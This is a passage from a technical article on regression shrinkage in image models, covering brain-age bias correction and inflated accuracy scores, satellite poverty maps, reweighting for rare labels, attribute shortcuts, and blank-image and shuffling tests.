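$$\text{corrected age} = \frac{\text{predicted age} - \beta}{\alpha}.$$

In the age example, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 20$, so the average prediction for 70-year-olds is 55. A 70-year-old with a predicted age of 60 therefore has a brain that looks older than is typical at 70, even though the uncorrected gap of −10 years suggests a young brain. The version with true age gives $60 + 70 - 55 = 75$, a gap of +5 years. The version that divides by the slope gives $(60 - 20)/0.5 = 80$, a gap of +10 years.

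With the same fitted line, the second gap is always the first divided by $\alpha$, so the two versions rank people in the same order but give gaps of different sizes. In an example from de Lange and colleagues, a 40-year-old has a predicted age of 50, and the fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 2. The correction that divides by the slope raises the predicted age to 96 and the gap from 10 years to 56. They point out that this makes it hard to compare differences between patients and controls across studies that used different corrections.

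### Why corrected scores can't measure accuracy

The version of the correction that uses true age puts the answer into the prediction. Suppose a model ignores the scan and predicts 40 for everyone. The fitted line has a slope of 0 and an intercept of 40, so the corrected age of a 70-year-old is $40 + 70 - 40 = 70$. Every corrected prediction is right, although the model has learned nothing from the scans.

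Models that do use the scan also get inflated scores. After correction, the only error left is the prediction's distance from the fitted line. If the original predictions are conditional means, their variance is $R^2$ times the variance of age, and a share $1 - R^2$ of it lies off the line. The corrected score is therefore

$$R^2_{\text{corrected}} = 1 - R^2(1 - R^2),$$

which can't fall below 0.75. A model with an original $R^2$ of 0.5 gets 0.75, and one with an $R^2$ of 0 gets 1.

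Published results are close to the values this formula gives. In UK Biobank, de Lange and colleagues found that correction raised $R^2$ from 0.53 to 0.76 and cut the MAE from 4.1 to 3.0 years. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* reports that $R^2$ rose from 0.76 to 0.81 in 179 participants, where the formula gives 0.82.

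Fitting the line on separate training data doesn't solve the problem, because the correction still uses the true age of each person in the test set. De Lange and colleagues tried this and got nearly the same inflated scores. They also shuffled the ages of up to 75% of the UK Biobank participants before training. The more they shuffled, the more the predictions clustered around the median age, and the more the correction improved the scores.

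Some papers nevertheless present the lower error after correction as a gain in accuracy. *Brain Age Estimation From MRI Using Cascade Networks with Ranking Loss* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists a lower squared error after linear correction among its contributions. *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* reports a median MAE of only 0.88 years after correction but warns that the improvement may be artificial.

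Dividing by the slope avoids this problem, and it usually increases the error because it also magnifies the noise. In *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis*, correction brought the correlation between true age and the gap from −0.24 to −0.03, while the MAE rose from 2.81 to 2.89 years. This rise suggests that the correction did not use each person's true age.

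The defence of using true age is that the correction serves the later analysis of the gap, where everyone's age is already known and the aim is to find out whether a person's brain looks old for their age. *Current challenges and future directions for brain age prediction in children* explains why some adjustment is needed. If the scans carry no information about age, the gap is a linear function of true age, so anything that changes with age will appear to be related to the gap.

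*Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* says that for comparisons between groups, it is enough to remove the effect of true age from the gap between predicted and true age, as long as the bias is linear and not severe. When doctors want to interpret one patient's gap, they need an explicit correction based on a line fitted to a large independent sample.

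This is a good defence of the adjusted gap, but it doesn't justify using the corrected scores as evidence of accuracy. The correction also can't make a poor model useful. The constant model above gives everyone a corrected gap of zero, so the gap can't distinguish patients from controls. De Lange and colleagues recommend inspecting the uncorrected predictions for this reason.

### Wealth maps from satellite images

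Shrinkage in wealth maps affects decisions about places and policies. Household surveys are expensive and cover few locations, so researchers train networks to predict wealth elsewhere from satellite images. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) uses data from about 69,000 survey locations in 30 African countries. The label was the International Wealth Index, a score from 0 to 100 based on what households own.

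The ResNet-50 had an $R^2$ between 0.74 and 0.76 on held-out locations, but the average slope of predicted against true values was 0.79. The map therefore makes poor places look richer than they are and rich places look poorer, and two places 40 points apart would appear about 32 points apart on average.

Shrinking predictions toward the mean can move places across a poverty line. Suppose the mean score is 40, the line is at 20, and predictions shrink toward the mean with a slope of 0.79. A place with a true score of 15 would get an average prediction of $40 - 0.79 \times 25 = 20.25$, just above the line, and could lose aid that it qualifies for. Random errors can also put places on the wrong side of the line. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) warns that a model with an $R^2$ above 0.75 can still make errors too large for deciding who gets aid by a threshold.

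Estimates of a policy's effect also shrink. If predictions equal $kY + m$ plus noise unrelated to the policy, the predicted difference between treated and untreated places is $k$ times the true difference. With $k = 0.79$, a programme that raised wealth by 5 points would appear to raise it by about 4, even if the places that got it were chosen at random.

The factor $k$ comes from comparing different places, so it may not apply to a change within one place. A programme that paid for metal roofs might show up clearly in satellite images, while one that gave people savings accounts might not show up at all. The estimated effect of the savings accounts could then be far smaller than $k$ times the true effect, and dividing by $k$ would not correct it.

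Pettersson and colleagues estimate $k$ and $m$ on labelled data that the network did not train on, then subtract $m$ from each prediction and divide by $k$. In a simulation with known policy effects, regressing the estimated effects on the true effects gave a slope of 0.54 without correction and 1.01 with it. Users of the map need no new surveys, which matters because cuts to American aid funding have made new survey data less likely.

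They also propose Tweedie's correction, which adjusts each prediction according to how quickly the density of predictions changes around it. On the real data, it raised the slope for regional average wealth from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the MAE from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 survey locations, the slope reached 0.99.

For World Bank and Chinese aid projects, the correlation between effects estimated from the map and effects estimated from the surveys was 0.958 before Tweedie's correction and 0.998 after it. The MAE fell from 0.69 to 0.57. The MAE is more informative here because multiplying every effect by 0.79 would leave the correlation unchanged.

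These gains are hard to explain from the published formula. It divides by $k$, but the researchers set $k$ to 1 in their experiments, which leaves only the density term. That term should average to zero within each group, treated and untreated, so it shouldn't change the estimated effect. The case for the simpler linear correction is easier to follow.

### Noise, underfitting and scarce labels

Whether shrinkage needs fixing depends partly on its cause. When the input is noisy, shrinkage is the best response under squared error, and a more flexible model won't remove it. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, showed this by training a network with over 4,000 parameters on a linear relationship. The slopes followed the formula already given for linear regression, falling to about 0.1 when the signal's SD was 0.3 times the noise's. Changing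 the weight decay strength made no difference.

For most photographs and scans, the noise in this sense is the variation in faces and brains among people of the same age, rather than graininess in the pixels. This variation makes the relation between image and age less exact, even if the camera is perfect.

An underfitted model shrinks its predictions more than the noise justifies. One sign of this is a slope below $R^2$. The satellite model passes this check, with a slope of 0.79 and an $R^2$ of about 0.75. The kernel ridge model in UK Biobank also passes, within rounding error, with a slope of 0.33 and an $R^2$ of about 0.34, calculated from an RMSE of 6.1 and an SD of 7.5.

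A model can pass the check without using all the information in the scans. de Lange and colleagues reached an $R^2$ of 0.53 in the same cohort, with different brain measurements and far more training data. The kernel ridge model had shrunk its predictions by about the right amount for the information it used, but better inputs or more examples would have justified less shrinkage.

Scarce labels add to shrinkage at the ends of the range. If the training set has thousands of places with a wealth score near 70 and only one near 80, the network has little basis for predicting 80. A developer can look for this by grouping held-out places by their predicted score. A model that predicts the conditional mean is right on average within each group, however noisy the images are. If places with predictions near 75 have an average true score of 80, the model is predicting too low at the top of the range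 for some reason other than noise.

These checks need held-out data, because memorisation hides shrinkage on the training set. In a simulation by Lee and Chen with 100 training examples, the slope for XGBoost was 0.98 on the training data and 0.32 on new data.

### Training remedies for rare labels

The simplest remedy for scarce labels is to give rare cases more weight in the loss. If a case with label $y$ has weight $w(y)$, the best prediction under squared error changes from the conditional mean to

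$$f(X) = \frac{E[w(Y)\,Y\,|\,X]}{E[w(Y)\,|\,X]}.$$

Suppose a network can't distinguish ten photographs, nine of 40-year-olds and one of an 80-year-old. It ordinarily predicts the mean age, 44, for all ten. If training gives the 80-year-old's photograph nine times the weight of each of the others, the prediction becomes 60. The error for the 80-year-old falls from 36 years to 20, but the error for each of the others rises from 4 to 20, and the RMSE rises from 12 to 20.

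Label distribution smoothing makes the weights less erratic. Suppose a dataset has 40 people aged 80, 2 aged 81 and 40 aged 82. Weighting by inverse frequency would make each 81-year-old count 20 times as much as an 80-year-old, even though the network can learn a lot about 81-year-old faces from the neighbouring ages. Smoothing replaces each age's count with a weighted average of its own count and those of nearby ages. A simple average over three ages gives 81 a count of about 27. The developer has to choose how many ages to average over, and the common ages still lose some accuracy.

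Feature distribution smoothing applies the same idea to the network's internal features. During training, it calculates the mean and spread of the features for each range of labels, smooths these statistics across neighbouring ranges, and adjusts each image's features to match. Predictions for rare ages can then draw on images of similar, more common ages. This works if appearance changes gradually with the label, but it can blur real differences if the change is abrupt.

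Balanced squared error instead aims for the prediction that would be best if all labels were equally common. It treats the label as normally distributed around the prediction $f(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and adds a term that depends on the training labels' distribution $p(y)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \int e^{-(y' - f(x))^2/2\sigma^2}\, p(y')\, dy'.$$

The first term is squared error, apart from scale. The second is larger when the prediction is close to many training labels, so it pushes predictions away from the crowded middle of the range.

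In the age example, with $\sigma$ set to the cue's noise SD of 15, the best prediction under this loss is the cue itself. Its RMSE in the original population is no better than that of always predicting 40, because the loss has removed shrinkage that was correct for that population. Removing the shrinkage makes sense if the model will be used on a population in which old and young people are as common as the middle-aged, or if errors at the extremes matter more.

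The satellite study tested a milder remedy, proposed by Ratledge and colleagues, which divides the training labels into five wealth bands and penalises the largest average error in any band. This raised the slope from 0.79 to 0.99 but lowered $R^2$ from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70. In the simulation of policy effects, it raised the slope only from 0.54 to 0.64, so it may not work as well on other datasets.

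## When the model predicts a group's mean from an irrelevant cue

A network can make widely varying predictions without using the intended signal. It may instead detect which camera, scanner or country an image came from and predict the average label for that group. Under squared error, that average is the best prediction from the cue alone. A plot of predictions against labels then has a flat line for each group instead of one for the whole dataset. The overall error can be far below that of always predicting the training mean, even if the predictions carry no information about the labels within each group.

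### Two cameras in different climates

Suppose two webcams supply equal numbers of photographs to train a model that estimates air temperature. The mean temperature is 5°C at the cold camera and 25°C at the warm one, with an SD of 6°C at each. The overall mean is 15°C, and the overall variance is $10^2 + 6^2 = 136$.

A model could always predict 15, or it could recognise the camera and predict 5 or 25. A third model uses only the sky, and its estimate $s$ equals the true temperature plus an independent error with an SD of 5°C. A fourth combines the sky with the camera's mean $m$. If temperatures and errors are normally distributed, the best combination is

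$$\hat{y} = m + \frac{36}{36 + 25}(s - m) \approx m + 0.59\,(s - m).$$

The table gives the RMSE in °C on the original data and two other test sets. In the balanced set, each camera photographs the full mix of temperatures from both places. In the swapped set, each camera photographs the temperatures from the other camera's original place, but the images still show which camera took them.

| Prediction | Original | Balanced | Swapped | Slope within each camera, original data |
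|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Camera's mean | 6.0 | 15.4 | 20.9 | 0 |
| Sky only | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Sky and camera | 3.8 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 0.59 |

On the original data, the camera-mean model has an $R^2$ of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.86 with the true temperatures. Its overall slope is also 0.74, so it passes the check for excessive shrinkage. After the swap, its $R^2$ is about −2.2, so it does much worse than always predicting 15.

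Real networks are more likely to resemble the combined model because it has the lowest error on the original data. A developer comparing models on an ordinary test set would choose it over the sky-only model, but its error would be nearly twice as large after the swap.

If the cameras never move, using a camera's identity is sensible, because it indicates the local climate, which helps predict the temperature. Using it becomes an attribute shortcut only if the link between camera and temperature may change when the model is used.

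### Cues that people cannot see

The cue can be invisible to people. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify which of 41 sites had produced a brain MRI scan. The networks were right 85% of the time, even after the researchers matched every scan's brightness distribution to a reference. Networks given only maps of how each brain had to be stretched to fit a standard atlas were still right 54% of the time. When the researchers replaced the real sites with ten random groups, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance.

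Disease status and scanner type both contributed to the accuracy, so some of this signal came from the people scanned. The experiment shows that the cue is available and hard to remove, but it doesn't show that brain-age models use it, because the networks predicted sites rather than ages.

Whether a network uses such a cue depends on how closely the cue tracks the label in training. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this with ImageNet photographs and 22 JPEG compression settings. They assigned a setting to each object class and varied how often the class's photographs had it. The stronger the link between setting and class, the more the setting interfered with the network's object recognition.

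When the links were strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs that had the same links as the training set. An ordinary test set shares those links, so the shortcut would have looked like an improvement.

Stojnić and colleagues greatly reduced the sensitivity by randomly blurring training images, changing their colours and turning some grey. Altering the colours is riskier for a temperature model, which may need the colour of the sky.

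### Deep spurious regression

*Shortcut to Nowhere* calls the regression version of this problem deep spurious regression. Each training case has an image $x$, a continuous label $y$ and an attribute $a$, such as the camera. The attribute is correlated with the label in training, but the relation changes in use:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\,|\,a) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y\,|\,a).$$

The aim is to predict well for every combination of label and attribute, including those with few or no training images.

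In a synthetic experiment that illustrates the problem, a network had to predict the rotation angle, between 0° and 180°, of handwritten 2s on red, blue, green or yellow backgrounds. Each colour had 450 training images in its own 45° range and 150 across the other three ranges, while the test set covered all colours and angles evenly.

After ordinary training, the MAE was 12.9°. A model that used only the colour would predict the four colour means, 45°, 75°, 105° and 135°, and its MAE on the balanced test set would be about 51°. Always predicting 90° would give an MAE of 45°. The network had therefore learned to use the rotation, and any effect of colour was to distort its rotation-based predictions.

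Combinations of colour and angle with more than 100 training images had an MAE of 7.5°, but those with 20 to 100 images had a higher MAE (20.2°) than those with none (13.5°). Some sparse combinations had low errors, while the worst had an error of 92°. Many handwritten 2s look similar upside down, which may explain some of the largest errors.

### Graded errors and all-or-nothing errors

A second experiment compared regression with classification. Both tasks used three background colours and had the same training distribution for each colour. The classifier's task was to name digits from 1 to 9, and the regression network's was to predict the angle of a rotated 2. The classifier's error was nearly all-or-nothing for digits outside a colour's usual range, while the regression error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the colour's usual range.

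This is what partial reliance on a group's mean would produce. If a prediction lies a share $\lambda$ of the way from the group mean $m_a$ to the true label $y$, its error is

$$|\hat{y} - y| = (1 - \lambda)\,|y - m_a|.$$

In the two-camera example, the combined model has a $\lambda$ of 0.59. At the cold camera it underestimates a 10°C day by 2 degrees on average and a 25°C day by 8. A digit classifier can't predict something halfway between a 3 and a 7. Part of the contrast also comes from the error measures, since a wrong digit counts as fully wrong however close it is to the right one.

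### Giving rare combinations more weight

*Shortcut to Nowhere* proposes two methods, L-MDS and F-MDS, that give more weight to rare combinations of label and attribute. They first divide the labels into bins and count the training images $n_{b,a}$ in each bin $b$ for each attribute $a$. Every image then gets a weight with two factors:

$$w = \frac{1}{\hat{p}_a(y)^{\alpha}} \times \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_{b,a}^{\,\alpha}}, \qquad \tilde{n}_{b,a} = \sum_{a'} K_{aa'}\, n_{b,a'}.$$

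In the first factor, $\hat{p}_a(y)$ is the frequency of label $y$ within attribute $a$, smoothed over neighbouring labels. The second factor uses a count that includes contributions from other attributes, where $K_{aa'}$ sets how much attribute $a'$ contributes to the count for $a$. Training minimises the average of $w$ times the absolute error.

The image experiments used square-root weighting ($\alpha = ½$). Without smoothing, the product of the two factors would then be proportional to $1/n_{b,a}$ within each camera. Within each camera, every temperature band that has images would get the same total weight, so if both cameras covered the same bands, the camera would no longer predict the temperature in the weighted data. Smoothing weakens this balance but keeps a few rare images from dominating training.

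The methods calculate $K$ in three steps:

1. They measure the distance between each pair of attributes. L-MDS uses the Wasserstein distance between the label distributions, which is the smallest average amount by which labels must move to turn one distribution into the other. F-MDS uses the distance between the attributes' average features in the network and updates it during training.
2. Multidimensional scaling places the attributes on a two-dimensional map that preserves these distances as closely as possible.
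3. A kernel turns the distances on the map into shares that add up to 1 for each attribute:

$$K_{aa'} = \frac{e^{-\|z_a - z_{a'}\|^2/2\tau^2}}{\sum_{a''} e^{-\|z_a - z_{a''}\|^2/2\tau^2}},$$

where $z_a$ is the attribute's position on the map and $\tau$ is the median distance between pairs.

If three cameras have temperatures with the same spread but means of 5, 8 and 25°C, the Wasserstein distances between them are 3, 17 and 20, with a median of 17. The first camera's shares are about 0.40 for itself, 0.40 for the second camera and 0.20 for the third.

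Suppose the three cameras have 200, 150 and 5 images near 5°C, and 5, 10 and 200 near 25°C. The first camera's smoothed counts are about 141 for cold days and 46 for warm days, so the second factor weights its warm-day images 1.7 times as much as its cold-day images. With the raw counts of 200 and 5, the ratio would be 6.3.

With only two cameras, the distance between them is also the median distance. The shares are therefore always 0.62 and 0.38, however different the cameras are, so the kernel measures similarity only when there are at least three cameras.

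### Results on faces, skies and satellite images

The benchmark includes three image datasets, all with test sets more balanced than the training sets:

- UTKFace, with age as the label and race, in five categories, as the attribute. It has 17,620 training images.
- SkyFinder, with outdoor temperature as the label and one of 47 webcams as the attribute. It has 64,945 training images, and individual webcams supplied between 14 and 3,464 of them.
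- PovertyMap, with an index of household wealth as the label and one of 20 countries as the attribute. It has 6,034 training images from satellites.

The table gives the MAE of ordinary training and of the two methods, averaged over five runs. "Unseen" means combinations of attribute and label range with no training images.

| Dataset and test images | Ordinary training | L-MDS | F-MDS |
|---|---|---|---|
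| UTKFace, all (years) | 7.39 | 7.30 | 7.22 |
| UTKFace, unseen | 9.83 | 9.79 | 9.54 |
| SkyFinder, all (°C) | 3.68 | 3.54 | 3.56 |
| SkyFinder, unseen | 5.22 | 4.78 | 4.74 |
| PovertyMap, all (index points) | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.488 |
| PovertyMap, unseen | 0.744 | 0.720 | 0.719 |

The better method cut the overall error by only 2% to 4%. In combinations with more than 100 training images, both methods did slightly worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. On SkyFinder, Rank-N-Contrast, which trains features to preserve the order of the labels, had a lower overall error of 3.49°C.

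These results don't show how much of the ordinary error came from a shortcut, because rare labels cause errors even when a network can't identify the group. On UTKFace, plain label distribution smoothing reached 7.23 years, practically the same as F-MDS, so accounting for race added little. On SkyFinder, the same smoothing raised the error to 3.85°C while both new methods lowered it, so the camera's identity probably matters more there. Both new methods need attribute labels for the training images, so they can't correct for a cue that nobody recorded.

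### Tests within groups

The simplest check is to calculate the correlation between predictions and labels separately for each group. If a model predicts only the mean label for each camera, the correlation within each camera is undefined because the predictions don't vary.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for unfamiliar data, applied this check to a wealth model that covered 23 African countries. The overall correlation was 0.82 for new places in countries from the training set, but it was 0.57 among rural places and 0.66 among urban ones. In new countries, it was 0.78 overall, 0.46 among rural places and 0.59 among urban ones.

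Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, found a similar drop in ten countries on several continents. Average rank correlations were 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. They suggest that much of the overall accuracy comes from separating urban from rural areas. An aid programme looking for the poorest villages could therefore do much worse than the overall correlation would suggest.

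Some drop in correlation within a group is normal, because labels vary less there. The sky-only model in the two-camera example has an overall correlation of 0.92 and a within-camera correlation of 0.77, even though it never uses the camera. Urban development is also a real sign of wealth, unlike the make of a camera. The satellite results therefore show that the models are less useful within groups, but they don't prove that the models rely on an irrelevant cue.

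The within-group slope measures how far predictions follow the label once the group means are gone. For each image, we subtract the group's mean prediction $\bar{\hat{y}}_g$ and mean label $\bar{y}_g$, then fit a line:

$$\text{within-group slope} = \frac{\sum (\hat{y} - \bar{\hat{y}}_g)(y - \bar{y}_g)}{\sum (y - \bar{y}_g)^2}.$$

A slope near zero means the model distinguishes the groups and little else. A middling slope is ambiguous, because a noisy signal also causes shrinkage. The combined camera model's slope of 0.59 is correct given how noisy its sky signal is, and its within-camera correlation is 0.77, the same as the sky-only model's.

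The two models differ when we compare images with the same label. On days when the true temperature is 15°C, the combined model predicts about 11°C on average at the cold camera and 19°C at the warm one, while the sky-only model averages 15°C at both. On a balanced test set, this gap raises the combined model's overall error. Such a set can be hard to collect because a cold place has few hot days, so some combinations of camera and temperature may have too few images for a reliable estimate.

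When a dataset includes the same places more than once, a developer can test how well a model predicts change, since subtracting one year's value from another's removes each place's fixed average. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) did this with wealth data collected about ten years apart in Malawi and Mozambique. Models that predicted wealth well in a single year often predicted the change little better than chance. The researchers suggest that those models may have overfitted to fixed features of each place. In Malawi, their own model had an $R^2$ of about 0.86 for wealth in a single year and 0.69 for the change. In Mozambique, the figures were about 0.74 and 0.46. Even a sound model will probably predict change less well, because a difference contains the measurement errors of both years.

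*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) defines a more direct measure for cases where the intended signal and the cue can be separated. The measure combines the signal from one case with the cue from another, then correlates the model's output with the label of the case that supplied the cue. In the two-camera example, this correlation would be 0.86 for the camera-mean model, 0.41 for the combined model and zero for the sky-only model.

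### Why a blank image can miss the cue

A blank image removes both the cue and the intended signal. The camera-mean model ignores the sky in every real photograph, but it may still return 15°C for a blank image, as a sound model might. A more informative test image keeps the cue and removes only the signal.

Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, used such images to test models that predict how far a photograph has been rotated. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. Rotating the photograph rotates the grid too, so the grid reveals the angle, except for whole quarter turns. Woehrer made patterns of random noise, which have no correct way up, and rotated them with and without a grid.

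On noise without a grid, 12.9% of one model's predictions fell within 5° of an angle that fits the grid, compared with 11.1% expected by chance. On noise with a strong grid, 96.1% did. Testing only on blank or noise images without the grid would therefore not have revealed the shortcut. When Woehrer added a grid to real photographs at 20° to their content, two models followed the grid in 97% of cases.

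The models that learned this shortcut were classifiers trained on angles divided into one-degree bins. Regression models trained on the same images mostly did not learn it, perhaps because the grid mainly reduced errors smaller than a degree or two, which barely affect a regression loss. That result may not extend to a cue like the camera in the two-camera example, which accounts for most of the label variance.

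A similar test is possible for webcams. SkyFinder marks which pixels are sky, so a developer could paint the sky grey and leave the skyline that identifies the camera. If the average predictions for a cold and a warm camera differ by nearly as much as before, the model relies heavily on the surroundings. But snow and bare trees are real evidence of temperature, so the developer should also check whether the predictions for one camera still follow the temperature from day to day.

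## Testing with blank images and image-free baselines

The blank-image test runs a trained model on images with no content and compares its outputs with the training mean and with its outputs on real images. It takes a few minutes and needs no new labels, but it tests only whether the model returns the same number when the image is blank. Blind baselines measure how low a predictor's error can go without access to the image.

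### Running the test

A developer needs the trained model, the training labels and a few hundred held-out images.

1. Calculate the training mean, and the mean and SD of the model's outputs on the held-out images.
2. Make several blanks the same size as the real images. Black, white, mid-grey and the average training image (the mean of each pixel over the training set) are enough to start with.
3. Put the blanks through the same preprocessing as the real images.
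4. Run the model with its settings for normal use and record the output for each blank.
5. Repeat with models from other training runs, if there are any.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Many pipelines rescale each colour channel by subtracting its average over ImageNet and dividing by its SD. For red, on a scale from 0 to 1, these are 0.485 and 0.229, so a black pixel becomes −2.1, a white one 2.2 and a mid-grey one 0.07. A developer who skips the preprocessing and gives the network an array of zeros is testing something close to grey, not black. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) avoids this problem by altering the pixels before the standard preprocessing. It tests vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text.

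Step 4 matters most for networks with batch normalisation. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean and SD within the current batch. A batch of identical blanks has almost no spread, so the image's contribution nearly vanishes and the network returns little more than its learned constants. Almost any model would then seem to ignore the blanks.

Some models also give different answers to the same image, and the developer should measure that variation first. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) measured it in models that choose driving actions. One model repeated its answer on only 21% of identical images, so a changed answer on a blank frame was weak evidence that it used the image. Another model gave unreadable replies to 54 of 144 blank frames, against 1 of 144 real frames. This made its replies seem to depend strongly on the image,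 but the readable replies showed no difference. An ordinary regression network always returns a number, and it returns the same number for the same image unless random cropping or dropout (randomly switching off units) is still on.

### Reading the outputs

Suppose the training mean is 40, as in the age example, where the best model's outputs have an SD of 10.6 years. The table shows four possible results.

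| Outputs on blanks | Outputs on real faces | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All near 40 | SD about 10 | The model responds to faces and returns to the mean without them |
| All near 40 | All near 40, SD below 1 | Collapse to the mean |
| 60 for black, 35 for white | SD about 10 | The model responds to faces, and the blanks resemble something it has learned |
| 60 for black, 35 for white | All near 40, SD below 1 | The model reacts to extreme brightness but not to differences between faces |

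The outputs on real faces distinguish the first row from the second. Even a good model may output the mean of 40 for an unfamiliar image such as a black square, but outputting 40 for real faces as well is evidence of collapse.

The SD of the real outputs also helps to judge whether a blank's output is close to the mean. If the real outputs have an SD of 10.6, an output of 45 for a blank is about half an SD from the mean. If their SD is 0.5, the same output is ten SDs away, and the blank has shifted the prediction far more than any face does.

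Varied predictions on real faces don't prove that the model predicts age well, because a network that has only memorised its training labels also gives varied ages to new faces. The blank-image test can't detect this because it doesn't use the test images' labels.

### What a blank image can mean to a network

An output far from the training mean doesn't show that a model uses the detail in an image either. For a model that estimates temperature from webcam photographs, a black frame may resemble night and a white one may resemble snow. If the training mean is 15°C but the night photographs in the training set average 8°C, then 8°C is a reasonable output for a black frame, but a model that used only overall brightness would give the same output.

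Some systems are trained with blank images, which have their own correct output. *Hydranet* (2018) describes a network that predicts a volume or a count from a three-dimensional image. During training, several copies of the network receive a set of images together, and each image has a fixed chance of being replaced by an all-black one. To predict from a single image, the developer sets the other copies' inputs to zero. If the copies' outputs add up to the total, the correct output for a black image is zero, whatever the mean count is.

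In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied blanks while comparing attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to a prediction. A common check replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a filler, such as black, and measures how quickly the model's output falls. They tried 11 fillers, including the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the attribution methods changed with the filler. On images made entirely of filler, an ImageNet classifier still predicted particular objects with high confidence in several cases. Picard and colleagues conclude that patches which look empty to people can contain information for a network, and that what counts as empty depends on the model and its training data.

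They also found that fillers that removed more information tended to make the image less familiar to the network. An odd output on a blank image may therefore come from its unfamiliarity alone. To address this, they constructed an image for each model that brings the features entering the last layer as close to zero as possible. These images differed greatly between models.

Such an image would be a poor choice for the blank-image test. When all of a regression network's last-layer features are zero, the network outputs its final bias, regardless of how it responds to real images. The developer could read that bias directly from the weights.

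Blank images are also easy for a network to recognise. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of nine vision-language models. At the best layer, the classifiers distinguished blank from real images with at least 99% accuracy in every model. This doesn't show that the models used the difference when they answered.

The choice of blank doesn't always matter much. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often a vision-language model answered questions it should have declined because it had no usable image. It answered 73% of the time with a black or white image, 74% with noise and 75% with grey, and these differences were within the margin of error. With a wrong image of a similar kind, it answered 79% of the time. A regression model can't decline, so the result may not carry over, and testing four blanks takes hardly more work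 than testing one.

### White images as a remedy for shortcuts

In an earlier study, *White Paper Assistance*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2021) treated a white image as neutral and argued that a classifier should give every class the same probability for it. They took any preference as a sign of shortcut learning. Their method alternates ordinary training with rounds on white images, in which a penalty pushes the outputs toward equal probabilities.

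To test it, they added a small black square to every apple in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They then put the same square on test images of the other 99 classes, where it would mislead a network that had learned to associate the square with apples. Accuracy on those images was 40.0% after ordinary training and 46.9% after training with the white images. Using noise or unrelated photographs instead of white images also helped, but less.

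In CIFAR-100, the optimal constant solution (OCS) gives every class equal probability because each class has the same number of training images. The equivalent for regression would be to penalize the gap between the model's output for a white image and the training mean. A model trained with this penalty would return the mean for a white image whether or not it used real images well, so white images could no longer serve as a test.

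### One published test on an image regression model

Seven searches, six of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, found only one published test of a trained image regression model on blank images. The searches did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, so there may be others.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction*, trained models to predict the difficulty of a mathematics question from a picture of it. The difficulty labels came from students' answers and ranged from about −2.9 (easiest) to 2.0 (hardest). They used 580 questions for training and 145 for testing. The main model was a vision-language model with a numerical output, trained on squared error. One version received only the picture, and another also received the question as text.

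After training, they replaced each test picture with a blank white image or with the picture from another question. The table shows the RMSE, averaged over three training runs. Always predicting the training mean gives an RMSE of 0.82.

| Model's inputs | Own picture | White canvas | Another question's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 0.52 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| Picture and text | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

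The picture-only model clearly uses its images, since it does much better than the constant with the right picture and much worse with the wrong one. In each training run, it necessarily returned the same number for every white canvas, but that number was not the training mean. The mean squared error of any fixed prediction is the label variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean label. The test labels have an SD of about 0.82, so an RMSE of 1.26 puts the white-canvas prediction about one unit from the average difficulty, further than a typical question is. The RMSE doesn't show whether the prediction was too high or too low. The model may have treated the white canvas as a question with very little on it.

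The RMSE on white canvases also varied between training runs, with an SD of 0.21, compared with 0.003 on the original pictures. Models that were equally accurate on the original pictures thus gave quite different answers to the same blank image, so a blank-image result from one training run may not hold for the next.

Results from the model with text show why a blank image and a wrong image are different tests. With a white canvas, the model's predictions still ranked the questions fairly well (rank correlation 0.68, against 0.79 with the original pictures) because the text was still there. Its RMSE was still worse than the constant's, so the canvas must have disturbed the scale or the average of the predictions. With another question's picture, the rank correlation fell to 0.11, because the predictions depended largely on the wrong picture rather than the correct text. Chen and colleagues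 point out that the picture contains the printed question as well as any diagram, so these tests don't show that the model uses the diagrams.

### Shuffling images between cases

Shuffling pairs each case's label with another case's image. Unlike blanks, these images resemble the training images. Shuffling doesn't change a collapsed model's error, but in the age example it raises the best model's MAE from 8.5 to 14.7 years, which is worse than the 12.0 years from always predicting 40. The best model's predictions vary as much as before, but each is now based on someone else's image.

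| Prediction | MAE with own photograph | MAE with another person's |
|---|---|---|
| 40 + 0.5(cue − 40) | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| The cue itself | 12.0 | 20.7 |
| Always 40 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| A random age from the training set | 16.9 | 16.9 |

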